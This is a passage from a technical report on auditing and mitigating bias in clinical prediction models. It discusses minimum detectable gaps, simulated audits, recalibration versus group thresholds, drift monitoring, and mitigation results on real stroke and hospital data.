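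The 16 diseases share one set of clinical coefficients and seem to differ mainly in how common they are. They are also far more common than many real targets of clinical decision support. Sepsis, for example, occurred in only 1.2% to 2.9% of the hospital visits that Dutta and colleagues studied. Their higher prevalence makes the simulated audit easier than a real one, because only sick patients count toward the TPR.

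### How large a gap has to be before the audit finds it

Roy and colleagues measured the gaps in a gradient-boosted tree model. For an attribute with more than two groups, they used the largest equalized-odds gap between any two groups. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counted how often the shuffled data had a gap at least as large as the real one. They called the gap significant if this was rare after correcting for the number of tests.

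Whether a real gap becomes significant depends heavily on the number of sick patients in the smallest group. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test would find with a stated probability, here 80%. Roy and colleagues calculate it for each attribute as

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of sick patients in the smallest group and *p* is an assumed TPR, which they set at 0.30. The 1.96 limits false findings to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% probability. The choice of *p* matters little. A TPR of 50% would raise the result by 9%.

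For sex, the smaller group has 149 sick patients. The square root of 0.42/149 is 0.053, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.15, or 15 percentage points. For age, the smallest group has about 30 sick patients, and the same calculation gives 33 points.

The next table shows the gaps for some attributes, averaged over the 16 diseases. The last column gives the number of diseases in which the gap was significant.

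| | Largest gap | Sick patients in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance together | 70.3 points | 3 | 102 points | not tested |
| Insurance | 50.9 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

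The data do not show that the model treats all ages equally, although an auditor who looked only at the last column might conclude that it does. With 30 sick patients in each of two groups, the difference between their TPRs has a standard error of about 12 points, so a measured gap of 11.3 points is compatible with a true gap of 34 points, or with a gap in the opposite direction. If the true gap were 20 points, the test would detect it only about 39% of the time. The data also do not show that a gap exists, because two groups of this size with identical true rates would differ by about 9 points on average by chance. A much larger cohort would show whether there is a gap, and the generator, unlike a hospital, can produce as many patients as needed.

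The gap between the sexes is also non-significant, but in this comparison the audit could have detected a moderate gap, and the generator added no bias by sex. The audit could still have missed a gap of 5 or 10 points.

Roy and colleagues also published a general table of the test's power, but its figures contradict each other. For 1,000 patients per group, the table gives a 15% probability of finding a 5-point gap, yet it lists 4.6 points as the minimum detectable gap, the smallest gap the test should find 80% of the time. The 15% agrees with the formula if about 140 of the 1,000 patients are sick, but the minimum detectable gap would then be 15 points, more than three times the published figure. The argument here relies on the formula rather than the table because the formula is the better guide.

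Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap also explains much of the pattern in the last column. Across the 15 single attributes, the rank correlation between the size of a gap and the number of diseases in which it was significant was 0.56. After this division, it was 0.78. Race has a larger gap than food security, but its gap was significant in fewer diseases because its smallest group is much smaller.

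The formula is a rough guide, and here it underestimates the chance of detecting a gap. The disability gap is little more than half its minimum detectable gap, so the formula gives about a one in three chance of finding it in any one disease, yet the test found it in all 16. There are several likely reasons. The test pooled patients from three simulated cohorts, while the counts seem to describe one. The equalized-odds gap can also come from the FPR, which is calculated from the much larger number of well patients. The formula also assumes that the comparison group is as small as the smallest group. These factors don't resolve the problem for age. Even three times as many sick patients would lower its minimum detectable gap only to 19 points, still well above the measured 11.3.

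### Groups too small to judge

The largest gap in the experiment has the least evidence behind it. Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance, which produced 14 intersectional subgroups (groups defined by two or more attributes together, such as uninsured Black patients). The gap was 70 points, but the smallest group had three sick patients on average. With three sick patients, the TPR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the true TPR were 30%, the model would miss all three in about a third of cohorts. The largest difference among 14 such groups would be big almost regardless of the model. The minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100.

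Roy and colleagues had not planned to test these combinations and do not present them as findings. A statistical test would not have revealed much about the smallest groups anyway, because a group of only a few patients may give no conclusive evidence of bias however large the gap looks (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025). Suppose a model catches 30% of sick patients elsewhere and misses all eight sick patients in a small group. If it also had a 30% chance of catching each patient in that group, it would still miss all eight 5.8% of the time (0.7 to the eighth power), just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance.

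*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. With the standard errors from Roy and colleagues' formula, the 51-point insurance gap would score about 31. The 70-point gap for race and insurance together would score zero because its interval includes zero.

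This stops an auditor from reacting to noise, but a score of zero, like a non-significant test, can mean either that the groups are equal or that one of them is tiny. The same paper uses a related measure of evidence in a training method, SAFER, which mainly corrects gaps with strong statistical support. SAFER would therefore do little to correct a real gap in a small group, so the minimum detectable gap is worth reporting for SAFER too.

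A hospital with millions of records has the opposite problem, since it may find a statistically significant gap of one point that is too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the measured gap is 12 points, with a standard error of 5 points. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 12 − 1.645 × 5, or about 3.8 points. This is above zero but below 5, so the hospital has good evidence of a gap but not of one larger than its tolerance.

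Tang and colleagues offer two tests. One keeps false alarms rare, so it suits a formal decision against a product. The other misses fewer real violations but raises more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance, so it suits early warning. Both are more informative than testing whether the gap is exactly zero, but neither can compensate for having too few sick patients.

An auditor can work out the necessary numbers beforehand. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that allows for different prevalences and group sizes:

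*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v*₁/*s*₁ + *v*₂/*s*₂) / (expected gap − tolerated gap)²

Here *n* is the total number of patients and *s* is each group's share of them. For an audit of the TPR, *v* is TPR × (1 − TPR) / prevalence, so auditing a rare disease requires many more patients.

In the invented sepsis example at the start of the report, the two groups had TPRs of 80% and 60% and prevalences of 10% and 5%, which give *v* values of 1.6 and 4.8. With equal-sized groups and no tolerated gap, the audit needs about 2,510 patients for an 80% chance of finding the 20-point gap. The 2,000 patients in the example would therefore have been too few, even for a gap that large. If the hospital tolerated a gap of 5 points, the audit would need about 4,470. Singh and colleagues show that the best division puts more patients in the group whose rate is harder to estimate. With no tolerated gap, drawing about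 63% of patients from the second group lowers the total to about 2,340.

They also suggest that an internal auditor who wants to conclude that a model is fair should reverse the test and start by assuming the gap is too large. With a small sample, the auditor would then conclude "not shown to be fair" instead of getting an apparently clean result. This requires a lot of data. By Roy and colleagues' formula, detecting a gap as small as 10 points takes about 330 sick patients per group. If 2% of visits involve sepsis, that is about 16,500 visits per group.

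### Looking for the cause with the wrong columns

Once KAISEN has found a gap, two measurements help determine whether the fault is in the model or the labels. The first replaces the disadvantaged group's proxy values with values typical of the reference group and records how much the predicted risks change. A large change suggests that the model depends on the proxies. The second compares how far predictions are from recorded outcomes inside and outside the group, where a large difference suggests that the labels are wrong. Roy and colleagues subtract from each measurement its value on the matched data set without injected bias. The larger excess determines the verdict, unless both are close to zero, in which case the verdict is "no material disparity".

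The procedure was correct in all 144 controlled runs, 48 in each of three settings. For diabetes, inflating the proxies raised the first measurement from 0.282 to 0.398 and barely changed the second. Wrong labels raised the second from 0.104 to 0.187 and slightly lowered the first.

In those cases only one cause was present at a time, and the auditor knew which columns were the proxies. Roy and colleagues then removed each of these advantages:

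| | "Model" | "Labels" | "No material disparity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes present | 21 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Inflated proxies, wrong columns checked | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

The procedure can return only one cause, so when both were present, every verdict missed at least one. A reader would think that about half of the cohorts had a problem with the model and the rest had a problem with the records, when all of them had both. A hospital that acted on the verdict would fix one problem and leave the other. Reporting the two measurements side by side would avoid this.

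The second, worse failure occurred when Roy and colleagues gave the procedure unrelated columns. It never identified the model as the cause, although the proxies were inflated in all 48 runs. In 36 runs it reported no material disparity. Replacing the values of columns that the model hardly uses changes its predictions very little, and the procedure treats that as a sign that the model is fine. In the other 12 runs it identified the labels as the cause, which would lead the hospital to check its records and leave the model unchanged.

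This failure is silent because the output is the same as for a model without the problem. The non-significant gap for age is another silent failure. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy columns before the audit, justifying them from medical knowledge and publishing them with the verdict, just as an auditor should publish the minimum detectable gap with a test result. They also suggest trying several plausible sets of columns and reporting the range of results. That would help if one of the sets includes the true proxies, which is not guaranteed.

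A real hospital also has no matched data set without the bias. Roy and colleagues needed one because the social gradient changes the first measurement even without injected bias. In the diabetes example, the unbiased data gave a value of 0.282, and the inflated proxies added 0.116. A hospital that had only the total, 0.398, could not tell how much of it reflected a real difference in health. The 144 correct verdicts therefore show that the measurements respond to the right causes under ideal conditions, but not how often the procedure would be right on hospital records.

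### Thresholds and recalibration

Roy and colleagues tried two mitigation methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Both used the four insurance groups. They fitted each method on one part of the data and tested it on held-out patients.

The first method, recalibration, corrects the predicted risks in each group with two constants, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

This is called Platt scaling. The second method starts from the recalibrated risks and searches for a cut-off for each group that minimizes the equalized-odds gap while keeping overall accuracy at or above 96% of its original level.

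| | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration error | Runs with a smaller gap | Runs with better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.9 points | 6.4 points | – | – |
| Recalibration | 51.8 | 5.8 | 19 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Recalibration, then group-specific thresholds | 22.4 | 5.8 | 48 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Group-specific thresholds reduced the gap in every run. Recalibration improved calibration in about two thirds of runs, but it widened the gap in 28 and narrowed it in only 19. On average, recalibration changed the gap by less than a point, and the confidence interval included zero. However, some runs showed large changes in each direction, so a single hospital could see its gap widen or narrow considerably.

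Both methods in effect move the groups' cut-offs. As long as *a* is positive, recalibration keeps the order of patients within each group, so applying one common cut-off to the recalibrated risks flags the same patients as applying a different cut-off for each group to the original risks. Recalibration sets these cut-offs by correcting the predicted risks, which does not necessarily make the groups' error rates equal.

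Recalibrating a model within each group can create an equalized-odds gap, as the blood marker from the earlier examples shows. Suppose the marker again follows N(2,1) in sick patients and N(0,1) in well ones, and does so in two groups, but 20% of the first group are sick and 10% of the second. A model that ignored the groups and used one cut-off on the marker would have no equalized-odds gap. If the model is then recalibrated perfectly in each group and flags everyone with a risk above 20%, the cut-off on the marker becomes 1.0 in the first group and 1.4 in the second, because a patient from the healthier group needs a higher marker value to reach the same risk. The TPR is now 84% in the first group and 72% in the second, a gap of 12 points, even though every predicted risk is correct.

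With equal error rates, as the invented sepsis alert showed, a smaller share of flagged patients are sick in the group with less disease. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any test

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

where *p* is now the prevalence. Suppose that an alert has a PPV of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, it catches 160 of the 200 sick ones. Since half of all alerts are correct, there are also 160 false alarms among the 800 well patients, and the FPR is 0.20. At a prevalence of 10%, it catches 80 of 100 sick patients and raises 80 false alarms among 900 well ones, so the FPR is only 0.089. No adjustment can remove this difference while keeping the PPV and TPR equal.

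Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The score had about the same PPV for both groups at the usual cut-offs, so its error rates had to differ because the reoffending rates did. Equal PPV and good calibration are separate requirements. In the marker example, the risks are perfectly calibrated, but the PPV is 57% in one group and 50% in the other.

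Other methods, such as calibrated equalized odds, make a partial compromise. According to *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, this method can equalize either the false positive rate or the share of missed cases between groups, but not both at once.

The choice between adjusting thresholds and recalibrating should depend on how clinicians use the score. A sepsis alert is either on or off, so the threshold is what matters. For predicted death in hospital, Roy and colleagues prioritize calibration, because doctors use the probability itself when they decide on intensive care or discuss the goals of treatment with families. If the model overestimates risk for one group, its patients may get too little treatment, even if the model ranks them correctly.

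An average calibration error can look acceptable even when predictions in part of the risk range are badly wrong. When Roy and colleagues divided each group's predictions into ten bins, the error in the worst bin averaged 34 points, about five times the usual average error. Some of this error must come from bins with few patients, since a bin with a single patient who had a predicted risk of 90% and stayed well has an error of 90 points. The race and insurance groups have the same problem, and the worst bin likewise needs a patient count beside it.

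### Objections to the perfect score

Group-specific thresholds succeeded in 48 of 48 runs, but Roy and colleagues judged them by the same measure the search had minimized when choosing them, the equalized-odds gap. Testing on separate patients rules out simple overfitting, but the comparison still favors these thresholds over the method designed to improve calibration. A more useful comparison would count missed cases and false alarms in each group.

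The drop in the equalized-odds gap also doesn't show whether the model caught more patients in the worst-served group or fewer in the best-served one. The limit on accuracy does little to prevent the second. If the original model was right for 80% of patients, the search could add as many as 32 errors per 1,000. The AUC stayed at 0.80, but it does not depend on the cut-offs, so it would not reveal such a loss. Mackin, Major and colleagues, in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, set stricter conditions for two real models, including a change of less than 20% in the number of alerts. Group-specific thresholds met these conditions.

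The bias was also of a type that is relatively easy to correct by adjusting each group's cut-off. Inflated proxies mostly shift a group's scores, and a different cut-off can cancel that shift, as it did for the low-reading device in the three-case example. Adjusting cut-offs would help much less in a group where the features predict the disease poorly. Even with the easier type of bias, a gap of 22 points remained. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the smallest insurance group had only about 39 sick patients in the test data, and perhaps a similar number for choosing its cut-off.

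Both methods require the patient's group at the point of care, even though the model does not use it. Thresholds suit software from an outside vendor because they need no retraining, as *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes. But a patient who arrives unconscious may have no recorded insurance, and coverage can change between visits. Two patients with the same score would also get different treatment because of their insurance, which a hospital would have to justify legally and ethically. The smallest combinations of attributes include too few patients to set a threshold.

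Roy and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 100% for the success rate, but the 48 runs are not independent, because the diseases share coefficients and each random seed supplies 16 of the runs. The monitoring experiment suggests that this dependence could matter.

### Monitoring the gap over time

A model that passes an audit can develop a gap later, for example when the patients or the record-keeping change. For this last step, KAISEN calculates the equalized-odds gap between patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid and those with commercial insurance, in successive windows of 1,200 patients. It keeps a running total:

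new total = old total + (current gap − baseline gap) − 0.005

The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. This is a CUSUM chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control. If the baseline gap is 22 points and the gap rises to 32, the total grows by 0.095 per window and passes a threshold of 0.31 in the fourth window, after the model has scored 4,800 patients.

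Roy and colleagues simulated a change by gradually lowering the scores of sick patients in the disadvantaged group. At the middle of three alarm settings, the monitor detected the change in 40 of 48 runs, after 2.5 windows on average, and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. At a stricter setting, the monitor raised only 11 false alarms but detected only 38 changes.

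The seeds probably matter so much because the monitor estimates the normal gap from only eight windows. If the true gap is 22 points but averages 19 in those windows, the total will rise by about 0.025 per window even with no change in the gap, and will be close to the alarm threshold after twelve windows. The seed with the false alarms did have a lower and more variable baseline. A noisy baseline has the opposite effect because it raises the threshold, as happened in the seed with the missed changes. An alarm tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore fail at another hospital, or at the same one a few years later.

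Changes in real hospitals are also more complicated than a steady fall in one group's scores. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, using operations from 2013 at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They followed the models until 2023, and the study covered about 1.7 million operations. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes, but the calibration gap for pneumonia narrowed because the predictions got worse for men. Whether monitoring showed the pneumonia gap growing or shrinking would therefore have depended on the measure used.

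Davis and colleagues also updated the models whenever calibration deteriorated in the whole population, which is how hospitals usually maintain them. For readmission, this brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. For pneumonia, it did not reduce that gap, and it improved calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap stopped narrowing. Women had only 9% of the operations, and the results for them had wide confidence intervals even in a national data set. A single hospital that checked the gap every few months would have data on far fewer women.

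## Twelve mitigation methods on simulated data and on real stroke data

Roy and colleagues tested two mitigation methods on simulated patients only. Souligne and colleagues, who developed the FairSelect toolkit, ran the same mitigation methods on simulated patients and on the records of real patients at risk of stroke, a comparison that most studies lack. On average, the methods narrowed the equalized-odds gap in the simulated data but widened it in the real data.

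FairSelect first trains a model without mitigation, then applies each method alone, then combines methods from different stages. Three methods change the training data, five change the training procedure and four change the outputs. Souligne and colleagues count these twelve but describe only eleven. The twelfth probably standardizes each group's measurements, since one simulated data set exists to test that. The toolkit works with seven types of model and measures gaps between groups that combine race and gender, such as Black women.

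### A simulated bias for each method

Souligne and colleagues generated a separate data set for each kind of bias, and each set contains the fault that one of the methods is designed to correct.

In the first, some outcome labels are wrong, but only for patients near the boundary between sick and well. The corresponding method, local massaging, changes labels in that region until the groups have equal recorded rates of disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each group are sick, but group B's records miss 20 borderline cases. Relabeling the 20 "healthy" patients in group B who look most ill would correct most of the errors. But if group B had only 80 cases, the same step would label 20 healthy patients as sick.

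In the second pair, the features predict the outcome differently in each group, so a single model either fits both groups imperfectly or mainly fits the larger one. The matching method avoids this by training a separate model for each group. Each model then has fewer patients to learn from, but this matters little in a simulation, which can generate as many patients as needed.

The third pair gives each group a different distribution of risk scores, so that the best cut-off differs between groups. The method then picks, for each group, the cut-off that maximizes Youden's *J*:

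*J* = TPR − FPR

In the earlier blood-marker example with the faulty device, where every reading in group B is 0.5 too low, *J* is highest at a cut-off of 1.0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and using these cut-offs removes the gap. In the example with the weak signal, where only group B's sick patients have lower readings, the best cut-off for group B is 0.75. This gives group B a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 23%, compared with 84% and 16% in group A. The TPR gap narrows from 15 points to 7 but does not close, and group B gets more false alarms.

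Souligne and colleagues call these data sets stress tests. Some of the injected biases are severe, but the tests don't require any method to identify what is wrong, which is the hardest part of the task. The data sets are best understood as a check that the software works as intended.

### The stroke patients

The test on real data repeated an earlier study of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The records came from All of Us, an American research program that collects health data from volunteers. The models used 385 features, including diagnoses, medications and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient would have a stroke within two years.

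Souligne and colleagues deliberately trained and tested the models on different populations:

| | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| States | AZ, MA, MN, PA, TX, WI | AL, FL, GA, IL, MI |
| Years in which follow-up began | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
| Patients | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| Black patients | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Stroke within two years | 7.1% | 14.8% |

This setup reasonably imitates what happens when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere, and it is a much harder test than the simulated ones.

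### Opposite results

The next table gives the average change relative to the same type of model without mitigation. For the two gaps, a negative number is an improvement.

| | Simulated, single methods | Simulated, combinations | Stroke, single methods | Stroke, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized-odds gap | −1.75 points | −3.31 | +7.2 | +16.3 |
| Demographic parity gap | −1.53 points | −2.85 | +6.1 | +15.9 |
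| AUC | −0.0014 | −0.0125 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.4 points | −2.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Runs with a smaller equalized-odds gap | – | – | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs with a smaller demographic parity gap | – | – | 27.4% | 26.2% |

Even the gains on simulated data are modest. Souligne and colleagues do not give the gaps before mitigation, so it is unclear whether 1.75 points is most of the gap or a small part of it. Combining methods nearly doubled the improvement but lowered AUC about nine times as much and accuracy about six times as much. The published changes in the gap range from −0.146 to 0.583 for single methods and from −0.234 to 0.938 for combinations. It is unclear which sign means improvement, but under either reading at least one single method widened the gap by at least 14.6 points, and at least one combination widened it by at least 23.4 points.

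On the stroke data, about three quarters of the runs did not narrow the equalized-odds gap. Some methods left the gap unchanged, but the average increase was large.

Part of that increase may come from an asymmetry in the measure. A gap of 6 points can shrink by at most 6 points but can grow by 94. If mitigation did nothing except shake up the predictions at random, a model that started with a small gap would tend to end with a larger one. This matters because the seven models started from very different places:

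| Model without mitigation | AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.826 | 36.0 points |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.824 | 50.0 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 6.3 |
| Support vector machine | 0.798 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 32.9 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 26.9 |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 100.0 |

The choice of model apparently mattered more than the choice of mitigation method. One of the largest improvements came from combining reweighting, an ensemble trained on balanced samples, and shifted thresholds, which cut the decision tree's gap from 100 points to 31 and raised its AUC from 0.653 to 0.757. But replacing the decision tree with a random forest, without any mitigation, would have given a gap of 6 points and an AUC of 0.824. The three methods with the highest AUC had gaps of 6, 36 and 50 points, so a developer who compared only the AUC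 would have had no reason to prefer the forest.

The small gap is hard to interpret because Souligne and colleagues do not publish the TPR and FPR behind each gap, and a model that flags nobody has an equalized-odds gap of zero. Without those rates, readers cannot tell how many strokes the forest detected in any group, or whether the runs that narrowed a gap did so by detecting more strokes in the worst-served group.

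### The case for combinations

In their discussion, Souligne and colleagues say the stroke results support combining methods. They write that combinations were more likely than single methods to improve both fairness measures, and sometimes improved predictions as well.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own averages. Combinations narrowed the equalized-odds gap slightly more often, in 26.2% of runs compared with 22.3%, but they narrowed the demographic parity gap slightly less often. When they widened the equalized-odds gap, the average increase was more than twice as large. The AUC also fell about four times as much. The discussion lists neural networks among the models with the strongest improvements, but according to the results section, no combination consistently improved both measures for the neural network.

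The data support a weaker claim, that a few combinations did well and that a developer would have to test many to find them. If a developer takes at most one of the twelve methods from each stage, there are 107 combinations for each model. Some will look good by luck on any one set of test patients, and Souligne and colleagues report the best ones' results on the same patients they used to pick them. It would be fairer to choose the combination using one group of patients and test it on another.

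The random forest's original gap could be due to chance. The best combination for this model, reweighting followed by the balanced ensemble, reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4. The test data contain about 353 strokes. If strokes were equally common in every group, about 100 would be in Black patients, roughly 50 in men and 50 in women. Two groups with 50 strokes each and the same true TPR of 30% would differ by about 7 points on average by chance. The original gap was no larger than that, so there may have been nothing for the combination to correct.

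### Why the methods failed on the stroke data

At least four explanations are plausible.

Each simulated data set had a known bias and a method suited to correcting it. The cause of the gaps in the stroke data is unknown, so most of the methods were probably correcting a bias that was not there. Local massaging, for instance, changes some patients' stroke labels. If the original labels were right, the model learns from errors that the method introduced.

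**Several biases may have been present at once.** Methods can then interfere with each other. Suppose group B's marker reads 0.5 too low, and one method adds 0.5 to group B's readings while another lowers its cut-off by 0.5 without accounting for the first. Either method alone would remove the gap. Together they give group B a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 31%, compared with 84% and 16% in group A, so the original 15-point gap returns in the opposite direction. A well-designed pipeline avoids this error by fitting the second method to the output of the first, but only if the patients used for fitting resemble those in the test.

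The population changed, and its stroke rate doubled. That doubling would not alter the gap by itself, because neither the TPR nor the FPR depends on how common strokes are. For the gap to change, something else about the patients has to change too.

The stroke rate within racial groups probably changed, because the larger share of Black patients cannot explain the higher overall rate. If each group's rate had stayed constant, 43% of Black patients and 3% of White patients would have had to have a stroke. One possible cause is that Souligne and colleagues included patients without a stroke only if their records continued beyond the two years. Patients who joined in 2020 or 2021 had less time to build up such records, so the later data may be missing many people who stayed well. Thresholds fitted on the earlier patients could then be wrong for the later ones.

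**The smaller groups had too few strokes.** The development data include 809 Black patients. At the average stroke rate, about 58 of them would have had a stroke, or fewer than 30 in each gender. A separate model for Black women would have to learn from those few cases how 385 features relate to stroke. Group-specific thresholds need less data, but a threshold based on 30 strokes is still unreliable.

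The same scarcity limits how precisely the gap can be measured. By Roy and colleagues' formula, the minimum detectable gap for a group with 50 strokes is about 26 points. Comparing a model before and after mitigation is somewhat more precise, because the patients are the same and many predictions do not change.

The decision tree's results suggest that at least one group was even smaller. For a gap of 100 points, the tree must have flagged every stroke patient in one group and none in another. False alarms can't explain the gap, because the tree's demographic parity gap was only 31 points. Such a result would be very unlikely with 50 strokes in each group but plausible with two or three. XGBoost's gap of exactly 50.0 points would also fit a group with very few strokes. Souligne and colleagues do not report the number of strokes in each group, though they warn that the measures become harder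 to interpret as groups shrink.

The study can't separate these explanations, because all four conditions changed between the simulated tests and the real one, but its results do limit them a little. The seven models used the same patients and had gaps between 6 and 100 points, so neither the population nor the data alone can account for the size of a gap. The better models also still ranked patients well in new states and later years, with an AUC above 0.82, which is evidence against a complete breakdown caused by the change of population.

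Most of the missing comparisons would be easy to run. Testing every method on every simulated data set, and reporting matched and unmatched pairs separately, would show how much the match matters. Putting two or three biases into one data set would test the second explanation. For the third, Souligne and colleagues could split the stroke patients at random, so that the training and test data come from the same states and years. For the fourth, they could shrink the simulated groups until each has 30 sick patients. If the methods stopped working at that size, the small groups would be enough to explain the failure.

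### Reweighting when one group really has more disease

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) isolated one kind of mismatch by applying reweighting to simulated data with no errors for it to fix. The labels were correct, and any difference in prevalence between the groups was real. The simulation covered 10,000 patients at a time and was repeated 3,000 times. One group had a disease prevalence of 10%, and the other had 7%, 10% or 13.5%. The second group made up either a fifth or half of the patients.

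Without mitigation, the model missed a larger share of cases in the group with less disease. Reweighting narrowed this difference, but partly by missing more cases in the group with more disease:

| Size of the group with more disease | Rise in its share of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of patients | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
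| Half | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Four fifths | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the first row, the share of cases missed in the smaller group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while the difference between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. An auditor who looked only at that difference would have called this a success. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

The reason is that reweighting makes the groups look equally sick in the training data. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, this shifts every patient's predicted log-odds by

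log-odds of disease in the whole population − log-odds of disease in the patient's group

When the group with a prevalence of 13.5% makes up a fifth of patients, the overall prevalence is 10.7%, and the shift is −0.26. A patient in this group with a true risk of 55% now gets a prediction of about 48% and falls below the 50% cut-off. The larger group mostly determines the overall prevalence, so its predictions hardly change.

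The harm appeared in all six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried, not just logistic regression, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points for the smaller group. With a decision tree, the groups barely differed in missed cases until reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points. So even on clean simulated data, with thousands of patients and no change of population, a standard mitigation method can widen a gap if the difference between groups is real.

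The result also depends on the labels being correct. If doctors had missed many cases in the smaller group, its recorded prevalence would be too low, and reweighting would raise its predicted risks, which may be what those patients need. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, where it is disputed whether racial groups differ in how often they have the condition or in how often they are screened for it, so reweighting could help or harm. Reweighting suited the synthetic brain scans because the difference there was artificial.

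Ionescu and colleagues included group membership as a model input and used a single cut-off. Many clinical models exclude race, and in those models reweighting might act through proxy features in ways that are harder to predict.

### Mitigation on other real records

Stroke prediction in one cohort is a narrow basis for judging a dozen methods, but other tests on real records also gave mixed results.

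Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, looked for methods that improve predictions for the group a model serves worst. They did not try to equalize error rates, because a method can do that by making predictions worse for everyone. The candidates included separate models for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, and distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the worst predictions.

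The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on five prediction tasks from three databases. The largest database had 212,140 hospital patients, and the tasks included predicting death in hospital, long stays and readmission. The methods rarely did better than ordinary training for any group. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group improved calibration for Black patients when predicting death in hospital, and training separate models did the same for two of the younger age groups. Distributionally robust optimization by age made predictions worse for younger patients.

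These models were tested on patients from the same databases as their training data, so mitigation can give disappointing results even when the population does not change. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that improving a model for a group may require more data from that group or less noisy measurements. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues later proved about generated patients.

A newer study shows that one measure can improve while another gets worse. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, predicted readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes at 130 American hospitals. Of the 20,203 hospital stays in the test data, 2,254 led to a readmission. They compared an ordinary random forest with one that had extra inputs marking missing data and weights to correct each racial group's share of the patients.

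The demographic parity gap between racial groups fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. But the ratio of the lowest group TPR to the highest also fell, from 0.44 to 0.29. If the model caught 60% of readmissions in the best-served group, it would have caught 27% in the worst-served group before mitigation and 17% after. The confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap widely because some groups had few readmissions, so this decline could be due to chance.

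Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An repeated the comparison on synthetic Medicare claims, where the demographic parity gap rose from 69.3 to 73.0 points. They present this as external validation but acknowledge that synthetic data may not reproduce real relations between subgroups.

In an earlier preprint of this study with the same title, Srisaan and Mateedulsatit (2026) had concluded that their approach could improve both fairness and predictive performance. For the published version, they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and could not reproduce that result. They also dropped their claim of a 22.4% reduction from one step of the method. Few studies of mitigation methods are reanalyzed this way, so it is hard to know how many other positive results could be reproduced.

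Mitigation did help in two Boston emergency departments. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models that predicted which patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to a general hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital. One method corrected the predicted risks within each group, and another searched for models that were accurate overall and missed a low share of admissions in the worst-served group. The researchers applied each method to race, ethnicity and gender separately, then to intersectional subgroups.

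At the general hospital, the average share of missed admissions across intersectional subgroups was 14.2% without mitigation, 13.2% when the method treated the attributes separately and 12.5% when it used their combinations. Average calibration error fell from 8.3 points to 7.4 with separate attributes and 6.5 with combinations. At the children's hospital, missed admissions fell only from 10.8% to 10.2%. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value throughout.

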